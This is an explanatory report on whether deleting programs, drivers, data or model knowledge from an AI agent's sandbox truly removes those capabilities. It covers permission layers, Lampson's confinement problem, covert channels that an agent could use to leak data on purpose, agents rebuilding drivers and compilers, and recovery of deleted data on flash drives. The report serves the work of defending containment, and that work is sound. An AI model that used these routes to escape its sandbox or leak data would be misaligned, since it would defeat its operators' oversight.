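# Whether removing software capabilities from an AI sandbox actually removes them

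## What does it mean to remove something from a sandbox?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs commands and writes software to complete a task, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Given a faulty program, an agent opens the files, changes them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as working "with little to no human oversight", so often nobody has looked at a command before it runs. Some commands will be mistakes, and others may serve an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

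People who run agents often put them in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the software inside can reach or change. The model itself can stay outside. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which the UK AI Security Institute released in August 2025 for testing models, a controlling program sends the model's commands into the sandbox to run. The institute's main worry at that time was accidental damage to infrastructure. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives a more general reason for the boundary: even a perfectly well-behaved model can run a dangerous command if nothing around it prevents this, and a model that an attacker has compromised achieves nothing with a command that its environment blocks.

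How well sandboxes contain AI agents became a practical question in 2025 and 2026, as agents got better at writing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. By March 2026, UK AISI had built a benchmark for sandbox escapes, which it introduced in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* In November 2026, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues wrote in *Airlock* that recent incidents had led OpenAI and other leading laboratories to re-examine the security of their training platforms.

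### The layers of a sandbox

An owner who wants a computer to have no network access can enforce this in five places, from the agent's own rules to the room the computer is in.

Permission rules are the innermost layer. The program that passes commands from the model to the machine checks each one against the rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person. On the example computer, a rule might block any command that opens a connection. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which range from full autonomy to a person approving every action. Lists of forbidden commands are weak because they name particular commands, and a computer usually has other ways to achieve the same effect. Rashidi's review describes a test of 1,709 such lists from public code, which found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind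 of bypass.

Next comes the operating system, and in particular its kernel, the core that decides which program may open which file or connection. In a container, a common kind of sandbox, the kernel shows a program its own private set of files, processes and network connections. On the example computer that set would contain no connection at all. But the program still shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, and "Code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it", as METR's *Isolation Levels* puts it. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the page is a guide for people who use its testing system.)

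*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that sandboxing works only if it covers every relevant effect. METR's guide gives the example of AI companies that let a model search the web from the company's own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. The model can then read the web even if its sandbox has no network connection. METR tells its users to count such a tool as network access.

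A virtual machine, a simulated computer that software runs on a real one, has its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls the simulated computer, but to reach the real one it must still get through the software that runs the simulation. A later section covers how well that barrier holds. To remove network access from a virtual machine, the owner would leave out the simulated network card. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for Apple's computers, sorts sandboxes largely by whether they share a kernel or have their own. It also reports, on partly anecdotal evidence, that most people who use coding agents run no sandbox.

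The virtual machine runs on physical hardware, including the processor, whose circuits can keep the memory of different programs apart, and the real network card. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute NIST, rates separation by hardware as generally harder to compromise than separation by software. But some tasks need a graphics processor, which none of METR's hardened sandboxes can give an agent. If a user insists on one, that part of the task runs in an ordinary container on the shared kernel.

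The last part is the room, including its cables, its other machines and the people who walk in and out. NIST's catalogue provides for barring phones and digital cameras from places that hold classified information, because the devices' sensors can record their surroundings.

An agent that controls a layer can generally control whatever is inside it. An agent that has taken over the operating system can ignore the system's permission rules, but it cannot plug in a cable, which is outside the machine.

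### Four things that people call removal

When the owner of the example computer reports that network access "has gone", the words can describe four quite different states of the machine.

The sandbox's owner may have forbidden network access with a rule. The network card, the software that operates it and the programs that use it are all still there, but the rule blocks their use. METR's sandboxes start this way, with no internet access. A line in a configuration file grants it, and the machines that run the sandboxes are part of a networked cluster whether or not that line is present.

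The owner may instead have deleted software or data, such as the driver (the program the operating system uses to control the card) or the stored passwords for the wireless network. The card is still in its slot, probably with power. An agent that writes software might replace the missing driver, and the deleted data might still be on the disk.

The owner may instead have switched the card off and left it in place. The switch could be a setting in the operating system, an option in the firmware (the software stored in a device that controls its hardware) or a mechanical contact on the case. A status screen that says "disabled" doesn't show which kind was used. Software can reverse the operating system setting and often the firmware option, but it can't reverse a mechanical switch that actually breaks the circuit.

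Finally, the owner may have taken the card out of the machine, which software cannot undo. Even then, the owner needs to know what else the machine contains, because many computers have a wireless chip on the main board as well as a card in a slot.

NIST draws the distinction slightly differently. In its control for ports and devices, it asks organisations to "disable or remove" them, either physically or logically, and rates the physical action as stronger. On this view, whether the change is physical or in software matters more than whether the part has been taken out. For example, no program can reconnect a port's cut wires, even though the port is still in the machine.

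### Guarantees and obstacles

A physical guarantee is a limit that no software inside the sandbox can break, as long as stated physical conditions hold. An obstacle is a limit that software inside could undo with enough skill, time or privilege. If the example computer has no network card, cable or radio, no program on it can open a network connection. If it has a network card but a rule forbids using it, the rule is an obstacle.

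Obstacles are often worth having, and some are very hard to get past. In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder described the "work factor", the amount of work a measure forces an attacker to do. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, they noted that the idea was familiar from physical security and applied only imperfectly to computers. A safe's maker can test how many hours of drilling the door will withstand, but nobody can measure how long an undiscovered software flaw will take to find, and once somebody has found it, using it again may take seconds.

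Whether removing a capability counts as a guarantee or an obstacle depends on the assumed adversary, especially its privileges and how much time it has. An agent with an ordinary user account may be unable to load a driver, while one with administrator rights can do so with a single command. More time also allows an agent more attempts, so a barrier that survives an afternoon's session may not survive a month of repeated trials.

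The remaining one is help from outside, the only one of the three that also affects physical guarantees. Privilege and time can't restore a missing network card, but a visitor can replace it in a moment by plugging in a wireless adapter. A physical guarantee therefore depends partly on nobody plugging anything in, which the owner has to enforce with locks and staff.

*Airlock* is a useful model of how to state such a limit. Abdollahi and colleagues run the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and rely on the processor's hardware and firmware to isolate them. They assume an adversary that controls the agent's entire machine, including the kernel, and may collude with the host computer's software. They trust the hardware, the firmware and the supervising machine, and exclude physical attacks. Under these assumptions, every file and network request the agent makes through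 the provided channels has to pass the supervisor's policy. They acknowledge that an agent colluding with the host could still pass information through the values or timing of certain requests.

Most sandboxes come with no statement nearly as exact. Even so, *Airlock* is still a high obstacle by the definitions above, because the limit holds only while the firmware and the supervising software contain no flaw that the agent can exploit.

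### Lampson's confinement problem

Removing the network card guarantees only that there is no network connection through that card. The sandbox's owner probably wants a broader guarantee that no information gets out. Providing one has been a research problem since *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer who runs a service program that somebody else owns. The program needs some of the customer's confidential data to do its work. Ordinary access control keeps it away from everything else, but doesn't ensure that it won't pass that data on to its owner. Wrong answers are at least evidence that the program computes badly, but a leak generally leaves no trace the customer could notice.

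Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data to its owner. The program might keep the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It might encode them in the bill, which the owner must receive. It might open and close files in a pattern that another program can read by checking whether the files are in use. Or it might vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a second program running at the same time can detect the changes in speed.

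He sorted these into three classes. Storage channels are places the operating system keeps where the confined program can write and an unconfined one can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the machine's load. For an agent on the example computer, a disk that someone later carries to another machine is a storage channel, the finished report that the user reads is a legitimate channel, and the time the job takes can be a covert one.

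Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" because even reading from a disk or sharing the processor involves the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill, and the operating system makes the program's visible behaviour match a specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Where this would use too many resources, he suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

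Lampson thought a rigorous way of finding every channel in a system of even moderate complexity was unlikely to exist, so anyone who tries to contain a program by removing things may always miss one. He also remarked in the note that noise does not close a channel. If the program has any effect on the machine, suitable coding will get a message through reliably, although perhaps very slowly. Engineers call the highest reliable rate the channel capacity and measure it in bits per second.

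Later work has mostly supported his ranking of the difficulties. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018), which follows the later habit of calling both storage and timing channels covert, describes a small kernel, seL4, with a machine-checked proof that rules out storage channels through any part of the machine that the kernel touches. Ge and colleagues judged that the formal methods of 2018 could not provide a complete proof against timing channels for any non-trivial system. They also considered covert channels impossible to prevent for virtual machines in a public cloud, which can communicate with the outside world anyway.

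That leaves Lampson's fallback of limiting the rate. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this protects less when the confined program can reason. An ordinary program has no particular reason to leak the most harmful part of a record. An agent can work out which single fact would do the most damage and use the whole channel to send it, provided that the receiver shares enough background to know which question is being answered. For example, it takes one bit to send whether a certain person has a certain diagnosis. The classical bounds still hold under this argument, and Schroeder de Witt grants that a low rate still helps where the harm is spread over many bits, as it might be with a large database. The note contains no experiment, so it does not show how readily current agents could coordinate this way. It does give defenders a reason to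 distrust a figure in bits per second that comes without an account of what those bits could convey.

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel unintentionally leaks information through a physical effect of computing. NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. A covert channel, as the term is used from here on, is a path not meant for communication that software deliberately uses to send information. NIST's *covert channel* entry refers to "two cooperating entities", a sender and a receiver.

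Side channels and covert channels can use the same hardware, and writers sometimes confuse the terms. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) distinguishes them by the sender's intention. Suppose the example computer's processor gives off a faint radio signal. A listener next door who infers an encryption key from the signal while an honest program runs is using a side channel, and the program is the victim. An agent that chooses its computations so that the signal carries a message is using a covert channel.

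The covert case is harder for a sandbox. Ge and colleagues treat it as the worst case for how much information can get through, because both ends cooperate. A rate measured on an unwitting victim may therefore greatly underestimate how fast an agent can leak information deliberately. The author of an encryption program can often close a side channel by rewriting the program so that its timing no longer depends on the key. We can't expect an agent that is trying to leak information to do the same, so Ge and colleagues hold that confinement needs protection that the system imposes on every program, whether or not the program cooperates.

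## If a program or driver is deleted, can an agent write it again?

Deleting a program removes a copy of its instructions for the processor. Anyone who can work out suitable instructions and get the processor to run them can restore what the program did. This rarely mattered in the past, because a person without the right driver would usually look for a download or give up. An agent that writes software can try to write the driver.

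The agent doesn't have to reproduce the deleted file. Many different programs can operate a given network card, and it needs only one that works. It can usually tell when it is making progress, too, because the card starts to respond. Some information is much harder to replace. A random 128-bit encryption key is one value out of about 3.4 × 10^38, and a wrong guess gives no hint of how wrong it was. If no copy of the key survives, programming skill won't bring it back. (Whether deleted copies survive is the subject of the next section.)

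Writing a driver doesn't help an agent if the kernel blocks it from loading any driver, or if the device, such as a network card, has been removed. If the device is still there and the agent can load code, deleting the driver protects only to the extent that the driver is hard to write. Two engineering projects from early 2026 give some idea of how hard that is, although neither tested a sandbox.

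### A Wi-Fi driver for FreeBSD

Vladimir Varankin, a software developer, wanted to run FreeBSD, a free operating system, on his 2016 MacBook Pro. FreeBSD had no working driver for the laptop's Wi-Fi chip, the Broadcom BCM4350. Most people in this position operate the chip through a small Linux virtual machine. Varankin wanted a driver that worked directly with the FreeBSD kernel, so he had AI agents write one.

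sk's *How AI Helped One Developer Build a MacBook WiFi Driver for FreeBSD* reports that the developer's first attempt failed. He gave Claude the existing Linux driver and asked it to adapt the code using LinuxKPI, a FreeBSD layer that imitates parts of the Linux kernel. The layer lacked features the driver needed, and the system kept crashing.

Varankin then started again by asking an agent called Pi to write a detailed specification of how the chip works. It ran to 11 chapters, and he had several other models check it against the Linux source code. After that, he opened a fresh project and told an agent to write a FreeBSD driver from the specification, without the imitation layer. The agent could log in to a virtual machine, build and load the driver, and observe the result. If the driver crashed the kernel, the virtual machine restarted in seconds and the agent tried again. A file of recorded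 decisions let later sessions keep track of earlier ones.

The finished driver finds and connects to networks on both common Wi-Fi bands, using WPA2 password security. Varankin wrote none of the code, but he decided to abandon the first approach, ordered the specification, arranged the checks and set up the test machine. He may also have chosen to write about 5% of the driver in Zig, a newer programming language. sk credits the agents with that choice, but on a FreeBSD mailing list Varankin explained it by his own preference for Zig. The Zig code caused extra work and was later removed.

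The work seems to have taken about two months, according to readers who discussed Varankin's write-up on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One of them, who had experience with storage drivers, guessed that a person new to kernel code could have produced something reasonably stable in two weeks. Even if that guess is optimistic, the agents were not obviously faster than a competent programmer.

In a message of 10 March 2026 in *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI*, Varankin (2026) mentioned known issues he was still fixing and said he was not proposing the driver for inclusion in FreeBSD. He also did not think current AI could produce "something reliable in one go".

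The next day another subscriber asked how long it would take to do the same for the Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer whose Broadcom chip connects to the processor differently. By 28 March, Varankin had reported that he and "mainly agents" had connected one to his home Wi-Fi and sent traffic to the internet. He called the code "a mess", and the standard kernel had needed patching. His message also lists the chip's firmware files on the machine's disk. A driver of this kind loads such files into the chip at start-up. The agents did not need to write them, so the experiment does not show whether they could have.

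#### Could he have used an existing driver?

OpenBSD, a related operating system, has had a driver for this family of chips for about a decade. Some programmers doubted that the AI project had been worth the trouble, since adapting the OpenBSD driver looked easier. When a mailing list subscriber raised that possibility, the FreeBSD developer Zeeb (2026) replied in *porting bwfm from N/OBSD* that at least three or four people had started on it over the years and that "everyone went silent". Adrian Chadd noted on the list that the Linux driver supports more functions than OpenBSD's.

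The objection may well be right about the engineering, but an easier route to a working driver makes deleting the original less effective. Zeeb's answer also shows that some of the protection came from people losing interest. An agent running in a loop with a test machine can keep going for much longer than a volunteer with other things to do.

A more serious objection is that the agents had the Linux driver to learn from. One participant in the Hacker News discussion wrote that the usual problem in driver development is finding documentation of what the code should do, which manufacturers often release only under confidentiality agreements. Others thought an agent could write a driver by trial and error, or by studying one for another system. They offered no demonstration, and another commenter warned that a wrong command can permanently damage some devices. Varankin's project does show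 that agents could use published knowledge of a chip to write a driver for an operating system that lacked one. This often applies to deleted drivers, because many have public source code, which a model may have seen in training.

### Doing without a compiler

Deleting the compiler as well might not stop an agent from replacing a deleted driver. A compiler translates the text that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run, so without one, the agent's new driver would be only text. But a compiler is also a program, so the agent might be able to write a new one.

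Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, wrote a C compiler from scratch. Each agent worked in its own container on a shared body of code. It claimed a task by writing a small file that the others could see, did the work and merged it with theirs. No agent was in charge. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access, and the compiler, which they wrote in Rust, depends only on Rust's standard library.

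The resulting compiler can build a Linux 6.9 kernel that starts on three processor families. It also compiles several large programs, including the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler has gaps, though. On the x86 processors common in PCs, Linux needs a small piece of start-up code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler could not get it below 60, so it calls GCC, the standard free compiler, for this part. The agents had also begun an assembler and a linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into a file the machine can run, but these were still faulty, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs the agents' compiler produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed,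 because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

The project relied on GCC more than this suggests. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the remaining files with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different place. He says he spent most of his effort on tests and environments of this kind. An agent on a machine with no compiler would have neither GCC to compare with nor Rust to write in, so the experiment does not show that an agent can recover from deletion.

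However, compiling Linux is a far bigger job than compiling one driver, so an agent that needed only the driver could use a much cruder compiler. Models were also improving quickly at this task. When Carlini gave the same project to earlier Claude 4 models, the first ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project, and its successor produced one that compiled Linux.

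#### How little has to be left on the machine

Most compilers are written in the language they compile, so in practice people build them using a ready-made copy. If that copy has been tampered with, it can plant a flaw in everything it builds, including the next version of itself. The Bootstrappable Builds project therefore tries to make the ready-made part as small as possible. The project aims to make software trustworthy, not to contain AI, but its results show how much of a toolchain (the compiler and the programs that go with it) somebody could delete and still rebuild.

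Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that Guix, a version of the GNU/Linux operating system, could build more than 22,000 linked packages starting from a 357-byte program, about the length of three English sentences. That program only converts pairs of digits and letters into the bytes they stand for. This is enough to build a slightly more capable translator, which builds another, and so on up to a simple C compiler. That compiler builds a better one, and several stages later the process produces an old version of GCC, and then modern software. Guix counts the 357 bytes as source code because they correspond one for one to a listing that a person can read.

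In 2023, the chain still did not include the Linux kernel it ran on or the ready-made 25-megabyte program that directed the build. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and building the standard C library has required Python since 2018, so the volunteers had to find routes through older versions and repair them along the way. Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) record a June discussion of shpack, a newer project described as producing a basic Linux environment from a few hundred bytes. One participant asked whether it could work without a Linux kernel already running.

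Building GCC from the 357-byte program also requires the source code for every stage, which people wrote, much of it over decades. But only the 357 bytes and the directing program have to be there in runnable form, and an agent can write text. Deleting compilers therefore makes building software slower and more laborious, but not impossible, for an agent that can write bytes to a file and run the file. To prevent that, the owner has to forbid running new files. The rule would also have to cover interpreters such as Python, which run programs directly from their text, and it would work only as well as the software that enforces it.

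### What deletion still buys

Deleting software delays an agent by anywhere from minutes to months. When a program belonging to one of the Hacker News readers no longer compiled on an older version of macOS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, built and installed a repair within minutes. The compiler took two weeks and the Wi-Fi driver about two months. An agent whose session lasts an afternoon, and whose machine is wiped afterwards, would not have time to finish even the two-week job. But these times come from models of early 2026, and the two longer cases involved a good deal of human help, so they are a poor guide to how long a newer model would need.

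Rewriting deleted software is also easy to notice. An agent that runs an installed program may leave a single line in a log, but one that has to write a driver first will leave many new files, failed builds and quite possibly kernel crashes. Carlini's agents wrote 140 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), and one of them accidentally shut down the loop that was running it. These traces help only if somebody reads the logs, and they help less when the agent's assigned task is to write low-level software, because they then look like ordinary work.

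Deleting a program also prevents anyone from exploiting its flaws. This is the traditional reason for stripping a system down, and it applies to human attackers as much as to agents. Research on software debloating tries to go further by automatically cutting unused code from the programs that remain, but the measured results are less encouraging than one might expect.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) tested 10 debloating tools on 20 programs. On programs of medium and high complexity, the tools produced a passable smaller version only 22% of the time. The researchers then gave the original and trimmed programs the same varied inputs and looked for differences in behaviour. Only 13% of all attempts had produced a sound and robust program. The trimmed programs were also usually not significantly more secure on the study's measures.

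One reason is that tools have to estimate which code is unused. Some run the program on sample inputs and cut whatever did not run. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (2026) compared the output of such tools with a record of the code that should stay, and found that they can remove up to 94% of it. The resulting programs are unstable and may have new exploitable weaknesses. For example, a check for malformed input seldom runs in normal use, so a tool that relies on sample runs may remove it. More cautious tools, which analyse the code without running it, keep programs working but remove very little.

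Correctly removing code from a program can still give an attacker new code fragments to exploit. An attacker who can't insert code into a program can sometimes string together short fragments of the code already in it, which researchers call gadgets. *Is Less Really More?* (2019) found that in all 21 cases it examined, at least 35% of the usable gadgets in the smaller program had not existed in the original, and in 12 cases the new ones were the majority. They appear by accident, because the compiler arranges the remaining code differently when the source code changes. For years, debloating papers treated a falling number of gadgets as a sign of better security, but the number can fall while an attacker gains a fragment that was missing before.

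These findings are about removing parts of a program, and they give little reason to avoid uninstalling a whole program that nothing else needs. Uninstalling it removes all of its flaws without changing the code of other programs. This is still a sensible precaution because it leaves fewer ways to break the other limits on the agent, but the number of megabytes deleted is a poor measure of that benefit.

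### Removing the knowledge from the model

If an agent can rewrite a deleted program because its model knows how, somebody might also try to remove that knowledge from the model. Developers have mostly tried this with knowledge of biology and hacking, to prevent misuse, rather than drivers or compilers. Their attempts still show how completely a model can lose an ability.

The largest recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and change its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company reduced the model's hacking abilities amid growing fear of AI-powered cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) says that Moonshot removed material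 on cyberattacks from the training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

So the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The most likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was improving at the same time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding. The timing of the removal probably matters too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Anything K3 had learned about attacks in the earlier stage, called pretraining, was presumably still there.

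Filtering the pretraining data is a more thorough approach. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It tested the models' knowledge of the subject using harmless questions on neighbouring topics as a stand-in. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation and kept the knowledge out about as well as existing methods applied to a finished model.

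Filtering a subject out of the pretraining text takes longer to undo than training a finished model to "unlearn" it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, note that a little additional training on the subject, known as fine-tuning, rapidly reverses unlearning. They then tried to improve on filtering, with medicine as the subject to be kept out. Between ordinary rounds of pretraining on the filtered text, they trained the model to be worse at predicting medical text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring it up to the level of an unfiltered model. Stronger suppression also makes the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it is meant to learn, although this trade-off became more favourable as the models got larger.

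A factor of 20 makes retraining much harder, but an attacker with enough text and computing power can still do it, so in this report's terms all of these methods create obstacles. They also address a person who has the weights and retrains the model, whereas an agent at work usually can't retrain itself. It can fill a gap more easily by reading. A model that never learned how a certain chip works can read the chip's manual, or another system's driver, if either is within reach. Varankin's agents worked largely from a description of the chip that other agents had extracted from the Linux driver.

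Medicine and dangerous biology are also easier to filter than programming would be, because they consist largely of facts and a developer can find most of the documents that contain them. Writing a driver or a compiler depends on general coding skill, and a developer who removed that would no longer have a coding agent. A developer could plausibly withhold specific knowledge instead, such as the details of one chip, and the agent might then have to work those out by experiment. None of these studies measured how long that would take.

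## Does deleted data stay deleted?

An agent doesn't need to rewrite a deleted driver, or guess a deleted key, if a copy is still on the machine. Often one is, because deleting a file normally erases very little. The file system, the part of the operating system that organises a disk, keeps an index of where each file's contents are. When somebody deletes a file, the file system removes its entry and marks the space as free. The contents stay until the system reuses the space, which could take minutes or years.

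Forensic software can find deleted files by reading the disk directly and ignoring the file system's index. In tests on flash storage under Windows and Linux, *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) recovered 100% of the data after ordinary delete commands.

The traditional remedy is to overwrite the file before deleting it. This works on a magnetic disk because the disk puts the new data in the same physical place as the old. Damaged areas that the disk has stopped using are an exception, because they may still hold old data that a program can no longer overwrite. Many government standards called for overwriting several times with different patterns, in case a laboratory could detect traces of the earlier contents. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) knew of no public demonstration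 that anyone had recovered data in bulk from a magnetic disk after such overwriting. They then showed that the same methods often fail on flash drives.

### Why flash drives keep old copies

Flash drives, which include solid-state drives (SSDs) and USB sticks, store data as electric charge in chips. A chip can write to a small unit called a page, but it can erase only a whole block of pages, typically 64 to 256 of them in the drives of 2011. Writing can change a 1 to a 0, and only erasing can change it back. To alter one page in place, the drive would have to copy the rest of the block elsewhere, erase the block and write everything back. This would be slow, and each erasure wears the chip a little.

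When a program overwrites a file on a flash drive, the drive's controller, a small processor with its own firmware, usually writes the new version to an empty page. It then updates a table that translates the addresses the computer uses into physical locations. The old version stays intact until the controller erases the block containing it, at a time the program doesn't control.

Drives also contain more flash memory than their advertised capacity, and the computer cannot address the surplus. In the drives that Wei and colleagues tested, the surplus was 6% to 25%. The controller makes further copies when it moves data to free up blocks. After writing 1,000 small files to a drive and taking it apart, the researchers found up to 16 old copies of some files.

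### What was left on the chips

To measure how much data each erasing method leaves behind, Wei and colleagues filled drives with recognisable 88-byte "fingerprints". Each had a serial number and a checksum, so they could tell which write a surviving fragment came from. After applying an erasing method, they dismantled the drive and read the chips directly, bypassing the controller. The hardware cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

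The researchers started with the erase command built into many drives, which tells the controller to wipe everything. Eight of their 12 drives were supposed to support it. One of the eight encrypted its data, so they couldn't tell whether the command had worked. Of the other seven, four erased reliably. Two erased everything only if their firmware had recently been reset. Otherwise, they erased just the first address and returned an error. The last drive returned a success message, but all its data was intact and a computer could still open its file system.

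Next, the researchers tried overwriting whole drives, using the eight that did not encrypt their data. Two passes were usually enough to erase everything. But one drive still held about 1% of its data, or 1 gigabyte, after 20 passes. A commercial program that followed a four-pass US military standard left a single fingerprint on another drive.

Overwriting individual files was much less effective. None of the 13 methods that Wei and colleagues tested worked in every case, and in the worst cases about three quarters of a file's contents remained on an SSD. Overwriting all the free space on one SSD 100 times still left at least 79% of the deleted data. Wei and colleagues also put seven flash chips through a degausser, which destroys magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, and it had no effect on the data in any of them.

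### Drives since 2011

The biggest change for deleted files has been TRIM, a command the operating system uses to tell a drive which addresses are no longer in use. The drive's controller can then erase the data there when convenient. *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (2011) tested 16 SSDs and could recover nearly all the data without TRIM, but at most 27% of blocks with it, depending on who made the controller.

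Results for SSDs remain uneven. *SSD Forensic* (2023) reports fully restoring most deleted files from a SanDisk drive, but nothing after the drive was formatted. Some archive files disappeared within a couple of hours, while two of the four sets of test files were still intact after 12 hours. Dahlan, Yudhana and Yuliansyah (2026), in *Static Forensic Analysis of File Carving on SSDs*, still describe recovery from SSDs as less successful than from traditional drives. It would be unwise to rely on an SSD to erase deleted files without knowing its model and settings.

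Some drives now return zeroes for a deleted address as soon as they receive the TRIM command. Rossmann, who founded a data-recovery company, explains on the page *DZAT and NAND Physics* that the chips may still hold the data until the controller physically erases it. Recovery software on the computer finds nothing, but a laboratory that reads the chips before then might recover the data.

Wei and colleagues proposed that controllers remove single files by "scrubbing", which turns every remaining 1 in the old page into a 0. Hasan and Ray (2020), in *Data Recovery from "Scrubbed" NAND Flash Storage*, later recovered some or all of the data from scrubbed pages. The original zeroes had lost a little charge over time, so the researchers could tell them apart from the new ones. They needed direct access to the chip to do this.

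Even a new drive may hold somebody's old data. In *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025) examined 1,211 cheap USB drives sold as new and recovered meaningful earlier data from 76 of them. The data was there because manufacturers had reused second-hand chips. They found no sign of this in 435 expensive drives.

### What software inside the sandbox can read

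Much of this research concerns someone with physical access to the drive, which an agent does not have. Software has to request data from the drive's controller by address, and the controller returns the current version. The 16 old copies that Wei and colleagues found had no addresses, so no ordinary request could have retrieved them.

This protection depends on the controller's firmware. In *Self-encrypting deception*, a 2019 study of SSD encryption, Meijer and van Gastel note that there are several ways to run one's own code on a drive's controller. By this report's definitions, an old copy on the chips is therefore behind an obstacle, though a high one. The obstacle is higher still for an agent in a virtual machine, which normally works with a simulated disk rather than directly with the drive.

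If nothing has overwritten a deleted file and the drive hasn't processed a TRIM command for it, its contents still have an address, and a program with permission to read the disk directly can find them. Programs in a container normally lack this permission, but an agent with administrator rights in a virtual machine can usually read every address on its simulated disk.

When someone prepares a sandbox by copying an existing machine and deleting what the agent should not have, some of the deleted files may still be on the simulated disk. Starting with an empty disk and copying over only the files the agent needs is safer, because it doesn't depend on finding everything that should be deleted.

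### Clear, purge and destroy

Sanitisation means treating a storage medium so that its data cannot be recovered. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current US guidance, which NIST published in September 2025, defines it as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Whether a drive counts as sanitised therefore depends on who might try to read it, such as a curious colleague with free software or a government laboratory.

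Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguished three levels in their public draft of July 2025. Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, says the final version keeps them.

Clearing a storage medium means replacing the data in every location the user can address. This protects against simple recovery through the user's normal interface. It might involve overwriting the drive once or, if the device doesn't allow that, resetting it to its factory state.

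Purging makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but leaves the medium potentially usable. On a flash drive, it generally means using a dedicated sanitise command, which can reach areas that ordinary writing misses. According to the draft, the owner then has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command properly. Three of the drives in the 2011 experiment had faulty implementations.

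Destroying a medium means making data recovery just as infeasible and leaving the medium unusable, for example by melting or incinerating it. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. The draft also advises against relying on shredding, except for the least sensitive data, because drives now store so much data in a small area.

Properly clearing a drive may be enough for an agent confined to a sandbox, because clearing is designed to prevent recovery through the drive's ordinary interface, which is the one the agent has. It would not be enough if the drive later left the building, so the owner might reasonably clear the drive between sandbox sessions and purge or destroy it before disposal.

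The draft also discourages sanitising only part of a drive, because the dedicated commands usually apply to the whole device and data may have spilled into areas that the owner doesn't know about. It says the old practice of overwriting a disk many times achieves very little, and recommends purging or destroying the disk instead.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

Overwriting a large drive takes hours, and an owner who rents storage from a cloud company can't physically reach the drive. Cryptographic erase avoids both problems. The drive or operating system encrypts everything before storing it, and the owner later erases the data by destroying the key. The encrypted data, including any old copies, stays on the chips but is useless without the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard say cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only workable way to purge data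 from cloud storage.

It works for the reason given in the previous section, which is that no amount of programming skill helps an agent guess a random key. But this protects the data only if certain conditions hold:

- The data was encrypted from the start. If someone turned encryption on after saving a sensitive file, an unencrypted copy may remain, and the draft says not to use cryptographic erase in that case.
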